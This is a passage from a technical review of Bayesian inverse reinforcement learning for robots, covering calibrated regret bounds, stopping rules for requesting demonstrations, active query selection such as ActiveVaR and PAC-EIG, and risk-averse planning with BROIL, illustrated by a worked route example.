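| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

Differences in lane use distorted the feature count bound, but the Bayesian method also accounts for what the driver could have done instead. A driver who cared a lot about lanes would not have changed them at random, and one who did not mind collisions would probably have had some. Rewards that fit either description therefore have a low posterior probability and barely affect the bound.

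The gap between the first two policies is small, considering that one never hit a car and the other hit them regularly. A user with a threshold of 1.1 would have accepted both. The figures are averages over 20 runs, so the ranking may have been wrong in some runs.

### What a good result shows

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018) describe a more general version of this test, which statisticians use, in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*. They also draw a true value from the prior and simulate data from it, then count how many of L posterior samples fall below the true value. If the computation is correct, every count from 0 to L is equally likely, because the true value and the samples follow the same distribution given the data.

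Applying this to regret would check all levels at once instead of only 0.95. The bounds would be too low if the true regret ranked near the top too often, and the posterior would be too wide if it ranked in the middle too often. The test needs many trials because, in any single trial, a correct program can miss the true value and a faulty program with a very wide posterior can include it.

Tests of this kind reveal bad approximations. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, August 2026) compared three methods on 100 random 8×8 grids. The expert was Boltzmann-rational with β = 2 and gave five demonstrations of five steps each. A 90% interval for the reward of a state should contain the true reward in about 90% of states. The intervals from a Markov chain sampler contained it in 88.8% of states, those from the paper's new, faster approximation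 in 90.1%, and those from an older approximation called AVRIL in only 52.1%. AVRIL ties its rewards to a single estimate of the action values, so it leaves out much of the uncertainty.

Intervals for the rewards of single states can be well calibrated even if a bound on regret is not, because regret combines the rewards of many states and the bound depends on the least favourable combinations. Bajgar and colleagues found signs of this when they used each method to plan cautiously and scored the resulting policies on the worst 10% of rewards in the sampler's posterior. The new approximation scored 49.7 and the sampler 62.1, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100 under the true reward.

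Talts and colleagues stress that their procedure tests only the computation. Passing it does not guarantee that the posterior covers the truth for any particular data set, or that the model can represent the truth. The same limits apply to the grid experiments, where the rewards came from the agent's prior, the expert behaved almost exactly as the agent assumed, and the features captured everything that mattered. A poor result under those conditions would have indicated a fault in the sampling. A good result is necessary for trusting the method, but it is little evidence that the method works for an expert whose reward or behaviour differs from what the agent assumes.

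Brown and Niekum's prior also makes some realistic rewards extremely rare. When eight weights are drawn uniformly with absolute values that add up to 1, the largest averages 34% of the total. The probability that one feature takes up more than 90% is 8 × 0.1⁷, or less than one in a million. Yet a person might well care about avoiding a collision far more than about everything else combined, and two hundred random grids would almost certainly not include a reward like that.

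### Right on average, wrong for some

Credible bounds hold at the stated rate only on average over the prior. According to *Bayesian Workflow* (2020), intervals tend to contain the true value more often than stated when that value is near the centre of the prior. More frequent failures elsewhere can offset this, so the average still matches the stated rate.

An accuracy of 98% over 200 grids means that about four bounds were too low. The average doesn't show whether these failures were scattered at random, with every expert facing a small risk, or all involved one unusual kind of reward. In the second case, experts with that reward might get a wrong bound nearly every time.

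In the route example, all the failures occur at r = 2. Suppose a company sells the robot only to people who hardly mind red cells, half of them with r = 2 and half with r = 4. The agent's prior and calculations stay the same, but the accuracy of its 0.95 bound for the detour falls from 96% to 81%.

Experimenters could look for such weaknesses by drawing the hidden reward from a distribution other than the prior, or by fixing one reward and generating many sets of demonstrations. The bound is not guaranteed to hold 95% of the time in these tests, so it could fall short even if the program were correct. The shortfall would show how much the bound depends on the prior.

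### Tests with people

Tests with real people are harder because calculating the true regret requires the person's reward as a formula, which people do not have. Trinh and colleagues avoided this problem by having 11 participants either receive a randomly generated reward or design their own before demonstrating a grid task and a driving task. Even with a written reward, 14% of the grid demonstrations and 8% of the driving demonstrations were suboptimal.

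The study measured how many demonstrations the robot requested and how well the participants thought its final policy matched their intentions. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the Bayesian method an average of 4.31 for the grid and 4.15 for driving. These ratings are encouraging, but they do not measure how often a 95% bound held. With 11 people, it would also be hard to tell an accuracy of 95% from one of 80%, because even at 80%, all 11 bounds would hold about 9% of the time.

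*CRED* (2026) used another kind of feedback, in which people chose between pairs of robot trajectories. The researchers compared the rewards inferred from these choices with known ones. In a navigation task, the median correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.57 and 0.38 for two other methods. These correlations measure the quality of a single estimate. Checking whether the stated uncertainty was large enough would require a calibration test.

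*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) reports a study in which eight people rated the behaviour of simulated robots. They often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar returns, which a simulated teacher would not do. If people are equally inconsistent when they demonstrate a task, results with simulated experts will be too optimistic.

### Calibration on known cases

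Conformal prediction corrects bounds using past cases, without relying on a prior. Suppose an agent has computed bounds for 99 earlier tasks whose true rewards later became known. For each task, we subtract the bound from the true regret. We then add the 95th smallest difference to the agent's bound for a new task. If the new task is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any order of the 100 tasks is equally probable, its difference is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The corrected bound therefore holds with a probability of at least 95%, even if the agent's prior and behavioural model are wrong, although such errors make the correction larger.

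*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) applies this idea to reward models, which score language models' answers during training. The method calibrates an interval for each score on a separate set of answers with observed reward labels. The basic guarantee again holds on average, this time over real cases instead of an assumed prior. The paper notes that such an average can hide differences between individual inputs. Its guarantee for individual inputs holds only approximately, and requires a large calibration set and further assumptions.

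Demonstrations contain no reward labels, so we have no known regrets to sort. Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, calibrate on decisions instead, such as the routes that drivers take. They estimate the parameters behind the decisions and build a set of alternatives around the estimate. With a chosen probability, this set contains parameters that make the next decision optimal, but these need not be the true ones. If every driver takes the white route from A, r = 5 explains all the decisions, even if r is really 20. To bound the loss under the true parameters, Lin and colleagues have to assume that drivers' perceptions are, on average, not too far from the truth.

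Zheng, Zhou and Zhu (2026) note in *Beyond Prediction* that no method can guarantee coverage of a hidden parameter without additional structure. Their method, LatentCP, assumes a known rule linking the parameter to the observed response but needs no prior over the parameter.

In the route example, suppose 999 robot owners, each with their own r, make one choice at A, and at least 990 take the white route. Conformal prediction then gives the white route as the next owner's choice at the 99% level. If β = 0.5, an owner with r below 5.8 takes the red route more than 20% of the time. If more than 5% of owners had an r that low, more than 5% × 20% = 1% of all choices would be red. So at the 95% level, the next owner's r is at least 5.8, and the detour's regret is at most 2.2.

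This bound needs choices from many owners, and it depends entirely on β. Suppose every owner has r = 4 and β = 5, and so chooses much more carefully than the agent assumes. They would still take the white route 99.3% of the time. The agent would usually reach the same bound of 2.2, although the detour's regret would be 4 for every owner.

In November 2026, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, calculated how such errors weaken the guarantee. They study the hidden rewards behind people's choices between answers from a language model. Let γ be the allowed error rate for predicting choices, α the allowed error rate for the hidden rewards, and Δ the average error in the model's choice probabilities. The probability of missing the true relative rewards is then at most

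α(1 + Δ/γ)

With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, as in the route example, an average error of one percentage point in the choice probabilities doubles this limit from 5% to 10%. An average error of 19 points raises the limit to 100%, which guarantees nothing. The error for the careful owners with r = 4 is 37 points.

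## Deciding when enough demonstrations have been given

An agent that can bound its own regret can also decide when to stop asking for demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues require regret to be at most ε with a posterior probability of at least α. This holds exactly when the value at risk at level α is no higher than ε, so the agent only has to compare its bound with the user's threshold. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, had already proposed such a rule for unnormalised regret. They also set a maximum number of demonstrations, after which the agent reports that it could not reach the threshold.

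### From one demonstration to a decision

The agent repeats four steps:

1. It receives a demonstration, which is a single state and action in simple tasks and a whole trajectory in others.
2. It updates the posterior, draws candidate rewards from it and computes the best policy for the most probable reward.
3. It calculates that policy's normalised regret under every candidate and takes one of the highest values as its bound, with the allowance for sampling error described earlier.
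4. If the bound is at or below ε, it stops. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

In the route example, suppose r is again one of 2, 4, …, 20, the expert has β = 0.5, and the user tolerates a regret of 2 white cells at the 95% level. The expert repeatedly starts from A and takes the white route each time. The most probable value of r is then 20, so the agent plans to take the detour from B. The detour's regret exceeds 2 only if r is 2 or 4.

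| White routes in a row | Probability that r is 2 or 4 | 0.95 value at risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.115 | 4 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.067 | 4 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.039 | 2 | Stop |

With a perfect expert, the probability of r = 4 would stay at 1/9, and the agent would keep asking for demonstrations until it reached the maximum number. A single demonstration from B would be enough, because an expert who took the detour there would show that r is at least 8.

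Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a small grid that has a rewarding goal, harmful red cells and several starting cells. After two demonstrations, the bounds on the value at risk were all below 0.0074, because a third would have revealed nothing new about the reward. The worst-case feature count bound stayed high until the agent had seen a demonstration from every starting cell. Trinh and colleagues compared agents that received only informative demonstrations with agents that received only repeats or demonstrations that fit many rewards. The agents requested more demonstrations when the ones they received were more ambiguous.

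### Stable policies and correct predictions

Trinh and colleagues compare their method with two simpler rules, which they adapted from supervised learning. Under the unchanged-policy rule, the agent stops when its policy has stayed the same for a set number of consecutive demonstrations. Under the held-out rule, the agent sets aside some demonstrations, such as every third one, and stops when its policy chooses the expert's action in all of them.

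Neither rule measures regret. If a perfect expert always starts from A, the agent's policy never changes and the agent predicts every held-out choice correctly. The agent would stop under both rules, although the detour's regret from B is 4 if r = 4. A stable policy may simply mean that the latest demonstrations repeated earlier ones.

The held-out rule can also keep the agent asking for demonstrations it doesn't need. At r = 3 the two routes from A are equally good, so an agent that takes the red one loses nothing, but it fails the test whenever the expert takes the white one. The agent also can't learn from the demonstrations it sets aside for the test.

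Evidence from a real robot supports the same conclusion. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations of a robot arm putting a ball in a basket. Cowling measured how far each policy's actions were from the expert's in 25 held-out demonstrations, then compared these errors with the results of 930 trials on the arm. A version of Diffusion Policy, a method that generates actions by gradually removing noise, had the lowest error but succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. In 96% of its trials, the arm never left its resting position. The held-out demonstrations could not reveal this failure because the person demonstrating always moved the arm.

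Some of these errors cover different lengths of time, so comparisons between policies are rough, but SmolVLA and π0.5 can be compared fairly. After 200 demonstrations their errors were almost equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%. Nearly all of the difference came from trials in which SmolVLA never started moving. Within each kind of policy, lower held-out error went with more success, but the error predicted success no better than the number of demonstrations did, so it would have added little as a signal for when to stop.

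### Tests in simulation

Trinh and colleagues tested the three rules on four tasks. Two had discrete states, a grid and a driving task. The other two had continuous states: landing a spacecraft on the moon, and Lavaworld, in which the agent moves smoothly to a goal while avoiding lava. The simulated expert started from random states and always acted optimally, except in a separate experiment with noisy demonstrations. The agent used α = 0.95 and thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5 for normalised regret. For each rival rule, the researchers tried five settings and kept the two that best balanced accuracy against the number of demonstrations.

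To score the decisions, they used the hidden reward to sort them into correct stops, premature stops (regret was still above ε) and missed stops (regret was already low enough, but the agent did not stop). The F1 score combines these counts:

F1 = correct stops / (correct stops + ½ × (premature stops + missed stops))

With 90 correct stops, 4 premature ones and 6 missed ones, F1 is 90/95, or about 0.95. F1 would be the same with 10 premature stops and no missed ones. For a robot that lifts patients, a premature stop is far worse than an unnecessary demonstration, so a user would want the two counts reported separately.

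In the discrete tasks, the regret rule scored close to 1.00 at every threshold and needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. The statistical tests gave a more mixed picture:

| Regret rule compared with | F1 score | Demonstrations, discrete tasks | Demonstrations, continuous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged-policy rule | Higher | More (median difference 12%) | Fewer |
| Held-out rule | No significant difference | Fewer | Fewer |

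The unchanged-policy rule saved some demonstrations in the discrete tasks but led to more wrong decisions. In the continuous tasks, many rewards fitted the demonstrations and the most probable one kept changing, so the policy took a long time to settle. Both rival rules led the agent to request many more demonstrations there. The held-out rule still scored well, because an agent that matches the expert exactly usually has a good policy.

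The researchers also tested a rule for tasks with a baseline policy, in which the agent computes a lower bound on its percent improvement over the baseline and stops when the bound passes a threshold. In the discrete tasks, F1 was 1.00 for a threshold of 20%, 0.97 for 40% and 0.95 for 60%. In the continuous tasks, it was 0.99 at every threshold. The discrete scores fell because the lower bound is conservative, so the agent more often failed to detect that it had improved enough. On average, the agent needed demonstrations in 67% of the states in the discrete tasks and about six trajectories in the continuous ones, similar to the amounts needed under the regret rule.

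The two rules can give very different answers. In the route example, if the long way is the baseline and we divide by the absolute value of its return, the detour is a 55% improvement whatever r is. An agent with a threshold of 40% could stop before seeing any demonstration, even though the detour would have a regret of 4 if r = 4. With a threshold of 60%, only the shortcut could pass, and only if the agent were confident that r is at most 7.

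### Tests with people

In the study with 11 participants, each person taught the robot a grid task and a driving task under all three rules, without knowing which rule was in use. The regret rule used a threshold of 0.3. The unchanged-policy rule required three demonstrations in a row with no change in the policy, and the held-out rule set aside every fifth demonstration.

| Rule | States demonstrated, grid | Rating, grid | States demonstrated, driving | Rating, driving |
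|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret bound | 22% | 4.31 | 25% | 4.15 |
| Unchanged policy | 45% | 3.47 | 69% | 3.00 |
| Held-out demonstrations | 64% | 4.00 | 60% | 4.00 |

The savings in demonstrations were statistically significant against both alternatives in both tasks, but the differences in ratings fell short of significance, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.1. The study therefore provides good evidence that the regret rule saved people effort, and only weak evidence that they preferred the resulting policies.

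With the regret rule, people gave over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated expert needed at the same threshold. Trinh and colleagues suspect that people chose informative examples, whereas the simulated expert picked states at random. This could also explain why the unchanged-policy rule lost the advantage it had in the discrete simulations, since that rule always requires three more demonstrations after the policy has settled, however informative the examples are.

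### Checking after every demonstration

The agent checks its bound repeatedly and stops the first time the bound is low enough. In conventional statistics, repeated checking is a well-known source of error because each check adds another chance of stopping on a misleading result. Statisticians disagree about whether Bayesian methods need to correct for this. Zhou and Ji (2021), in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, show that the need for a correction depends on which error rate matters.

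The posterior does not depend on the stopping rule. Given the demonstrations, the probability that the agent would stop at that point is the same for every candidate reward, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. An agent that stops after three white routes has the same posterior as one that had planned to watch exactly three. This would no longer hold if the decision to stop gave further information about the reward, as it might if an expert watched the robot practise and stopped teaching once satisfied.

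Whenever the agent stops, the posterior probability of excessive regret is at most 1 − α. So if the true rewards follow the prior and the expert follows the behavioural model, on average at most a fraction 1 − α of stops are wrong, however often the agent checks. Zhou and Ji prove the corresponding result for drug trials, and *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) states a similar one for arbitrary stopping times.

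The error rate can be much higher for a particular true value. Zhou and Ji consider a trial with up to 1,000 patients that ends as soon as the posterior probability of a benefit exceeds 0.95. If the drug has no effect, the probability of declaring it effective is 0.05 with one check, 0.17 with ten and 0.39 with 1,000.

The same thing happens in the route example. Suppose r = 4, the expert has β = 0.5 and always starts from A, and the robot's policy is fixed as the detour. The detour's regret is 4, so with a tolerance of 2 the robot should never stop. If it checks once, after 20 demonstrations, it stops wrongly 2.6% of the time. If it checks after each of the 20, it stops wrongly 27% of the time. Most of these errors occur when the expert's first three routes are all white, which happens 24% of the time. The guarantee holds on average over all ten values of r, with only 4.0% of stops wrong,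 but it doesn't limit the error rate for an owner with r = 4.

The high F1 scores are averages over randomly generated tasks, so they do not rule out this problem. *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) accepts the argument from averages when the prior expresses someone's real beliefs, but not for some default priors. A uniform prior over reward weights should be treated with similar caution, because designers usually choose it for convenience.

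One remedy is to require more confidence before stopping. With α = 0.99 in the example, the agent needs at least six demonstrations before it can stop, and the rate of wrong stops at r = 4 falls from 27% to 6%. Designers could simulate many experts with the same reward and raise α until the error rate is acceptable even for the worst reward. Zhou and Ji describe a COVID-19 vaccine trial whose designers similarly set the thresholds for four planned interim analyses so that the overall false positive rate was 2.5%.

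Another option is to stop once the estimate is precise, whether or not it is favourable. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) discusses simulations with a fair coin, in which the experimenter could stop after any flip. Stopping when a Bayes factor (a measure of how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over another) was decisive led to the wrong conclusion just over 20% of the time, while stopping at a set level of precision never did.

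Repeated checks also make it more likely that sampling error will cause a wrong stop, because the agent draws new candidate rewards each time. Suppose the posterior probability of tolerable regret stays just below 0.95, and the agent uses the 99th smallest regret from 100 independent samples. One check passes wrongly 3.7% of the time, but at least one of 20 checks does so 53% of the time. These stops are nearly justified because the probability is so close to 0.95. If it were 0.90, at least one of 20 checks would pass wrongly 0.6% of the time. Trinh and colleagues use the same δ at every check. To keep the total below 5% over 20 checks, an agent could set δ to 0.0025 at each check, which requires at least 117 independent samples instead of 59.

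### Stopping rules in recent robotics

Engineers who test finished robots must also decide when they have run enough trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, warn against adding trials to a fixed-size test when its result is unclear. Their test lets an evaluator check the results after each trial and stop early, while keeping the probability of wrongly preferring the new policy below a chosen level. It needs up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. *AnyRank* (2026) applies the same principle to ranking policies. Such tests could check a robot after teaching ends, but someone has to record whether each trial succeeded. They also compare success rates, which do not show how far a policy is from the best possible one.

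*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a yes-or-no test of whether there are enough demonstrations for a related problem, in which the agent knows the reward but not the constraints the expert obeys. The agent infers a constraint that, with a chosen level of confidence, is at least as strict as the true one. With few demonstrations, this constraint is very strict, so the agent earns little reward. More demonstrations allow a looser constraint, and the agent stops asking for them when its policy reaches the reward the user wants. The agent can calculate its policy's reward directly, which it could not do if the reward were hidden.

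Recent work on teaching robots often fixes the number of demonstrations in advance. *DISEIL* (2026) gives every method in its main comparison 20 demonstrations and retrains after each one. In further tests with budgets of 10, 20 and 40, its own method's success rate was still rising, so 20 was not a natural stopping point. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) lets the robot learn when to request help, but it bases the requests on how well the robot's actions agree with the person's, so it has the same weakness as the held-out rule.

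More demonstrations do not always make a policy better. In the simulations of *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), success often failed to rise steadily with the number of demonstrations and sometimes fell. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which supplied Cowling's robot trials, found that a gripper controlled by Diffusion Policy typically missed the ball on its first attempt by 28 pixels in the camera image after 50 demonstrations, but by 120 pixels after 100. An agent that has passed a sufficiency test should therefore keep the policy that passed, or compute a new bound if it retrains.

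In *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025) predict how much further demonstrations would help. They train policies on different amounts of the existing data and measure how often each succeeds. They then fit a curve for each factor that varies between demonstrations, such as lighting or table height, and collect a fixed number of extra demonstrations for the factors whose curves predict the largest gains. In simulation, 20 extra demonstrations chosen this way led to an average success rate of 54.9%, compared with 48.1% when they were spread evenly over the factors. With 100 extra demonstrations, the rates were 66.9% and 55.4%.

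A team could also use such curves to stop when the predicted gain no longer justifies collecting another demonstration. However, a flat curve only means that more demonstrations of the same kind would not help. The curve would also be flat if a perfect expert kept giving demonstrations from A, even though a single demonstration from B could still reveal that the agent is planning to take the wrong route.

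## Choosing the next demonstration and a cautious policy

When an agent's bound on regret is still too high, more demonstrations of the same kind may not lower it. The agent can instead choose the situation for the expert's next demonstration. It can also switch to a policy that loses less under the candidate rewards it can't yet rule out.

### Asking where the possible loss is largest

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) proposed a rule called ActiveVaR. The agent assesses the best policy for the most probable reward, as in the sufficiency test, but calculates the value at risk of the policy's regret separately from each state. It asks the expert what to do in the state where the value at risk is highest, and repeats this until the highest value falls below the user's threshold.

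In the route example, suppose r is one of 2, 4, …, 20, the expert has β = 0.5, and the expert has taken the white route from A once. The agent plans to take the white route from A and the detour from B. Its plan for A is wrong only if r = 2, which has a probability of 0.043, so the 0.95 value at risk at A is 0. The value at risk at B is 4, so the agent asks for a demonstration from B. If the expert takes the detour, the probability that r is 2 or 4 falls from 0.115 to 0.015, and the value at risk at B falls to 0. Two more demonstrations of the white route from A would have lowered that probability only to 0.039. If the expert instead takes the shortcut, which has a 28% chance, the most probable value of r drops from 20 to 6, and the agent changes its plan.

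Choosing the questions doesn't distort the posterior. Each choice depends only on earlier demonstrations, so its probability cancels in Bayes' rule, as does the probability of deciding to stop.

The savings vary widely. When Trinh and colleagues added this rule to their sufficiency test in the two discrete tasks, the agent needed demonstrations in about 13% fewer states than with randomly chosen ones, and it decided when to stop just as accurately. Brown and colleagues found that random queries needed 3.45 times more demonstrations to bring the worst regret below 0.01 in a grid with a barrier and few rewarding features. They suggest that random queries do well when features and rewards are dense, because almost any state is then informative.

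Trinh and colleagues compare states by raw regret because they consider normalising it unnecessary work. But normalising divides by a random policy's regret, which differs between candidate rewards, so it can change which state ranks first. Suppose one state has a regret of 10 under a reward where a random policy's regret is also 10, and another has a regret of 2 under a reward where a random policy's regret is 1. The first state has the higher raw regret, but its normalised regret is only 1, compared with 2 for the second.

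People may find it awkward to name the right action for an isolated state. In a second version of ActiveVaR, the robot instead acts from the riskiest state, and the person marks the good and bad parts of what it did. An older method, ARC, chooses the trajectory that should reveal most about the reward. ARC learned more from each critique but took 866 seconds per round, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds.

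### Regret caused by a later choice

The regret from a state includes losses from every later decision, so the state with the highest regret may not be the one where the agent most needs advice. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two states. In the first, one action earns 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the second state. There, one action earns 10 and the other −10, and both end the task. The agent doesn't know which action is which, so it tosses a coin in each state.

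With γ = 0.9, the best return from the first state is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, and from the second it is 10. Tossing a coin earns 0 on average from either, so the regrets are 11 and 10, and ActiveVaR selects the first state. If the task is equally likely to start in either state, the average regret is 10.5. A reliable answer about the first state would reduce it only to 9.5, but one about the second would reduce it to 1.

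### Immediate regret and its three labels

The same paper proposes PAC-EIG to avoid this problem. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that regret is below ε with a posterior probability of at least 1 − δ. EIG stands for "expected information gain".

PAC-EIG uses immediate regret, which is what the agent loses by following its policy for one action and acting optimally afterwards:

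immediate regret(s) = V*(s) − Q*(s, π(s))

In the two-state example, it is 2 in the first state and 10 in the second, so the second state is the one to ask about.

Knowing the size of the regret is not always enough to act on. Suppose an agent can take a safe action that earns 0, or choose between two others, one of which earns 50 and the other −100. If it can't tell them apart, it takes the safe action. Its regret is certainly 50, so a method that only sought information about the amount of regret would see no reason to ask. PAC-EIG therefore compares the policy's action with each alternative a separately, using max(0, Q*(s, a) − Q*(s, π(s))), and gives each comparison one of three labels:

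- "Correct" means that the loss is 0.
- "Approximately correct" means that it is above 0 but below (1 − γ)ε.
- "Not correct" means that it is (1 − γ)ε or more.

The factor 1 − γ accounts for repeated mistakes. If the agent loses at most Δ in any one state, its largest regret R from any starting state satisfies R ≤ Δ + γR, so R ≤ Δ/(1 − γ). A policy with no "not correct" labels therefore has regret below ε. The middle label leaves a wide enough gap between the other two that an expert would behave measurably differently in those two cases.

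The agent is uncertain about these labels because it is uncertain about the reward. Entropy measures this uncertainty, and the expected information gain of a query is how much the expert's answer would reduce it on average. To estimate the gain, the agent groups its sampled candidates by the labels they imply. It then simulates expert trajectories from each possible starting state and compares each trajectory's probability within its group to its probability over all candidates. The query is informative if the groups predict different behaviour.

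Suppose the tolerance at B is 3 white cells, and the expert has again taken the white route from A once. There is only one choice, so the factor 1 − γ isn't needed. Compared with the shortcut, the detour is correct if r is at least 8, approximately correct if r is 6, and not correct if r is 2 or 4. These cases have probabilities 0.79, 0.09 and 0.12, so the entropy is 0.95 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A demonstration from B would remove 0.28 bits on average, and another from A would remove 0.14, so the agent should ask about B.

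### A limit on the number of queries

PAC-EIG comes with a proof that the agent will eventually reach its target if the expert is Boltzmann-rational with a known β. The three-step proof assumes that while the agent is learning, it takes the action most likely to be optimal in each state.

1. Suppose that no policy meets the target yet. The agent's policy then has a regret of at least ε with a probability above δ. Every reward for which this happens must produce an immediate regret of at least (1 − γ)ε in some state. With |S| states, at least one of them must have an immediate regret that large with a probability of at least δ/|S|.
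2. In that state, with |A| actions available, the agent's action is optimal with a probability of at least 1/|A|. But some alternative is better by at least (1 − γ)ε with a probability of at least δ/(|S|(|A| − 1)). If the alternative is better by that much, the expert chooses it at least exp(β(1 − γ)ε) times as often as the agent's action. If the agent's action is optimal, the expert chooses the alternative no more often than that action. The expert's answer therefore helps to tell the two cases apart, and the expected information gain is at least

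   g = δ(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|)

3. There are |S||A|(|A| − 1) labels in total over all possible policies, each with three possible values, so their entropy is at most |S||A|(|A| − 1) ln 3. Every query removes at least g on average until the target is met. The expected number of queries is therefore at most

   |S||A|(|A| − 1) ln 3 / g

One of the paper's experiments shows how loose this limit is. It used 10 × 10 grids with a separate random reward for each cell, five actions (four moves and staying put), β = 4 and γ = 0.9. For a target of ε = δ = 0.1, the initial entropy is at most 2,197 and g is 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, which gives a limit of about 9.1 × 10¹² queries. A version of the method reached that target by about the 50th query.

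The limit is so high because the proof assumes the worst case at every step. Since (1 − γ)ε is only 0.01, the proof has to allow for an expert who barely prefers the better action, and for queries that reveal almost nothing else. The paper doesn't claim the limit is tight. The proof shows that the agent can't keep asking useless questions forever, but it gives no practical estimate of how many demonstrations to plan for.

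### Results in grid worlds

Some earlier rules get stuck requesting uninformative demonstrations. Under one of them, the agent requests a trajectory from the state where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. In one test, the agent was on a grid with a "jail" cell that it couldn't leave. All actions there are equally bad, so a Boltzmann-rational expert picks among them at random. The agent asked about the jail every time and learned nothing useful. With PAC-EIG, or with a related method that seeks information about the reward itself, the agent learned an optimal policy within 10 queries in all 16 runs.

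On the 10 × 10 grids, each task could start from only two cells. The best method was a version of PAC-EIG that multiplies the immediate regret in each state by the expected discounted number of visits to that state. Its true regret had also reached zero by query 50. Unweighted PAC-EIG, the version in the proof, did about as well as ActiveVaR and the method that chooses queries to learn about the reward. The improvement therefore came from giving little weight to cells the agent would rarely visit.

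On 8 × 8 grids where the task could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched the new methods. Its flaw seems to matter less when the agent needs to know what to do nearly everywhere, and the paper still describes it as a strong option.

Villin and colleagues make a similar comparison for choosing environments instead of states. They compare their rule, without a warm-up, with an earlier method that picks environments where the current reward estimate is likely to perform worst. In a test on 1,000 new environments, the worst regret was 0.126 for their rule and 0.165 for the earlier method. If nobody can consult the expert between choices, their rule can also select all the environments in advance by treating the unknown reward as zero.

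### Average, worst case or a mixture

An agent may have to act before it can ask enough questions to know which route is better. Suppose the expert took the white route from A and then, when asked about B, took the shortcut. With β = 0.5, the mean of r is now 6.3, but there is still a 19% chance that r is above 8, which would make the detour better. The agent could pick one of the two routes or toss a coin between them.

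| Measure | Shortcut | Detour | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | −7.3 | −9 | −8.2 |
| Average return in the worst 5% of cases | −14.9 | −9 | −11.9 |
| Worst return | −21 | −9 | −15 |
| Average regret | 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 value at risk of regret | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Average regret in the worst 5% of cases | 5.9 | 6 | 3.3 |

An agent that maximises its average return takes the shortcut. Maximising average return also minimises average regret, as Ramachandran and Amir proved. An agent that plans for the worst return takes the detour because of one candidate, r = 20, which has a probability of only 0.001.

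Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a compromise called BROIL. It maximises

λ × (average performance) + (1 − λ) × (average performance in the worst 1 − α of cases)

The user chooses λ between 0, where only the worst cases count, and 1, where only the average counts. If performance is measured by return and α = 0.95, the agent at B takes the shortcut when λ is above 0.78 and the detour when it is below.

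The second term is the conditional value at risk. Brown and colleagues chose it partly because ordinary value at risk is computationally hard to optimise (NP-hard). The conditional version can be written as

max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α) }

where X is the policy's performance under a random candidate. For the shortcut, the best σ is −13, the return if r = 12. Returns below that fall short of it by 0.093 on average over all candidates, and dividing by 0.05 gives 1.86, so the result is −14.9, as in the table.

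This form turns the search for a policy into a linear program. Its variables are σ and the discounted number of times that the policy takes each action in each state. A policy's return under any candidate is a weighted sum of these counts, and linear constraints keep them consistent with the transition probabilities. In the solution, each action's share of a state's total is the probability that the policy takes that action there. Once the rewards had been sampled, Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

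### Caution about return is not caution about regret

Making an agent cautious about its return can cause it to fail a user's threshold for regret. With λ below 0.78, the agent at B takes the detour to avoid a very low return. But the detour is a poor choice if r is small, so taking it raises the 0.95 value at risk of the agent's regret from 4 to 6. The cautious policy would therefore fail a threshold of 5, which the shortcut would pass.

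The coin toss does better than either route, with a value at risk of 3. Regret is an average over the policy's randomness, so under every candidate for which one of the routes is best, tossing a coin has half the regret of taking the other route. This helps a robot that makes the trip many times, but on any single trip the robot still takes one of the routes and may suffer the full loss. The linear program could minimise regret in the worst cases directly, since V*(R) is a fixed number for each candidate. In the example, the coin toss is the best possible policy by that measure.

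Another version of BROIL subtracts the expert's return under the same candidate from the agent's return. If the comparison at B is with the expert's shortcut, the shortcut always scores 0 and the detour scores r − 8, which averages −1.7 and can be as low as −6. The agent then takes the shortcut for every λ.

The two versions also chose different paths in a test on a grid of red and white cells, where a single demonstration avoided red. The version based on return took a shortcut through a red cell even at λ = 0, because white cells might carry penalties too. The version based on the expert's return avoided red cells when λ was small, because the expert had visited only white ones.

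Another test involved maintaining ageing machines. Doing nothing was cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, particularly for the oldest machines. The policy never replaced a part at λ = 1, but at λ = 0 it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in those of intermediate age. Intermediate values of λ slightly reduced the average return but greatly improved the worst cases.

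### Cautious policies in continuous tasks

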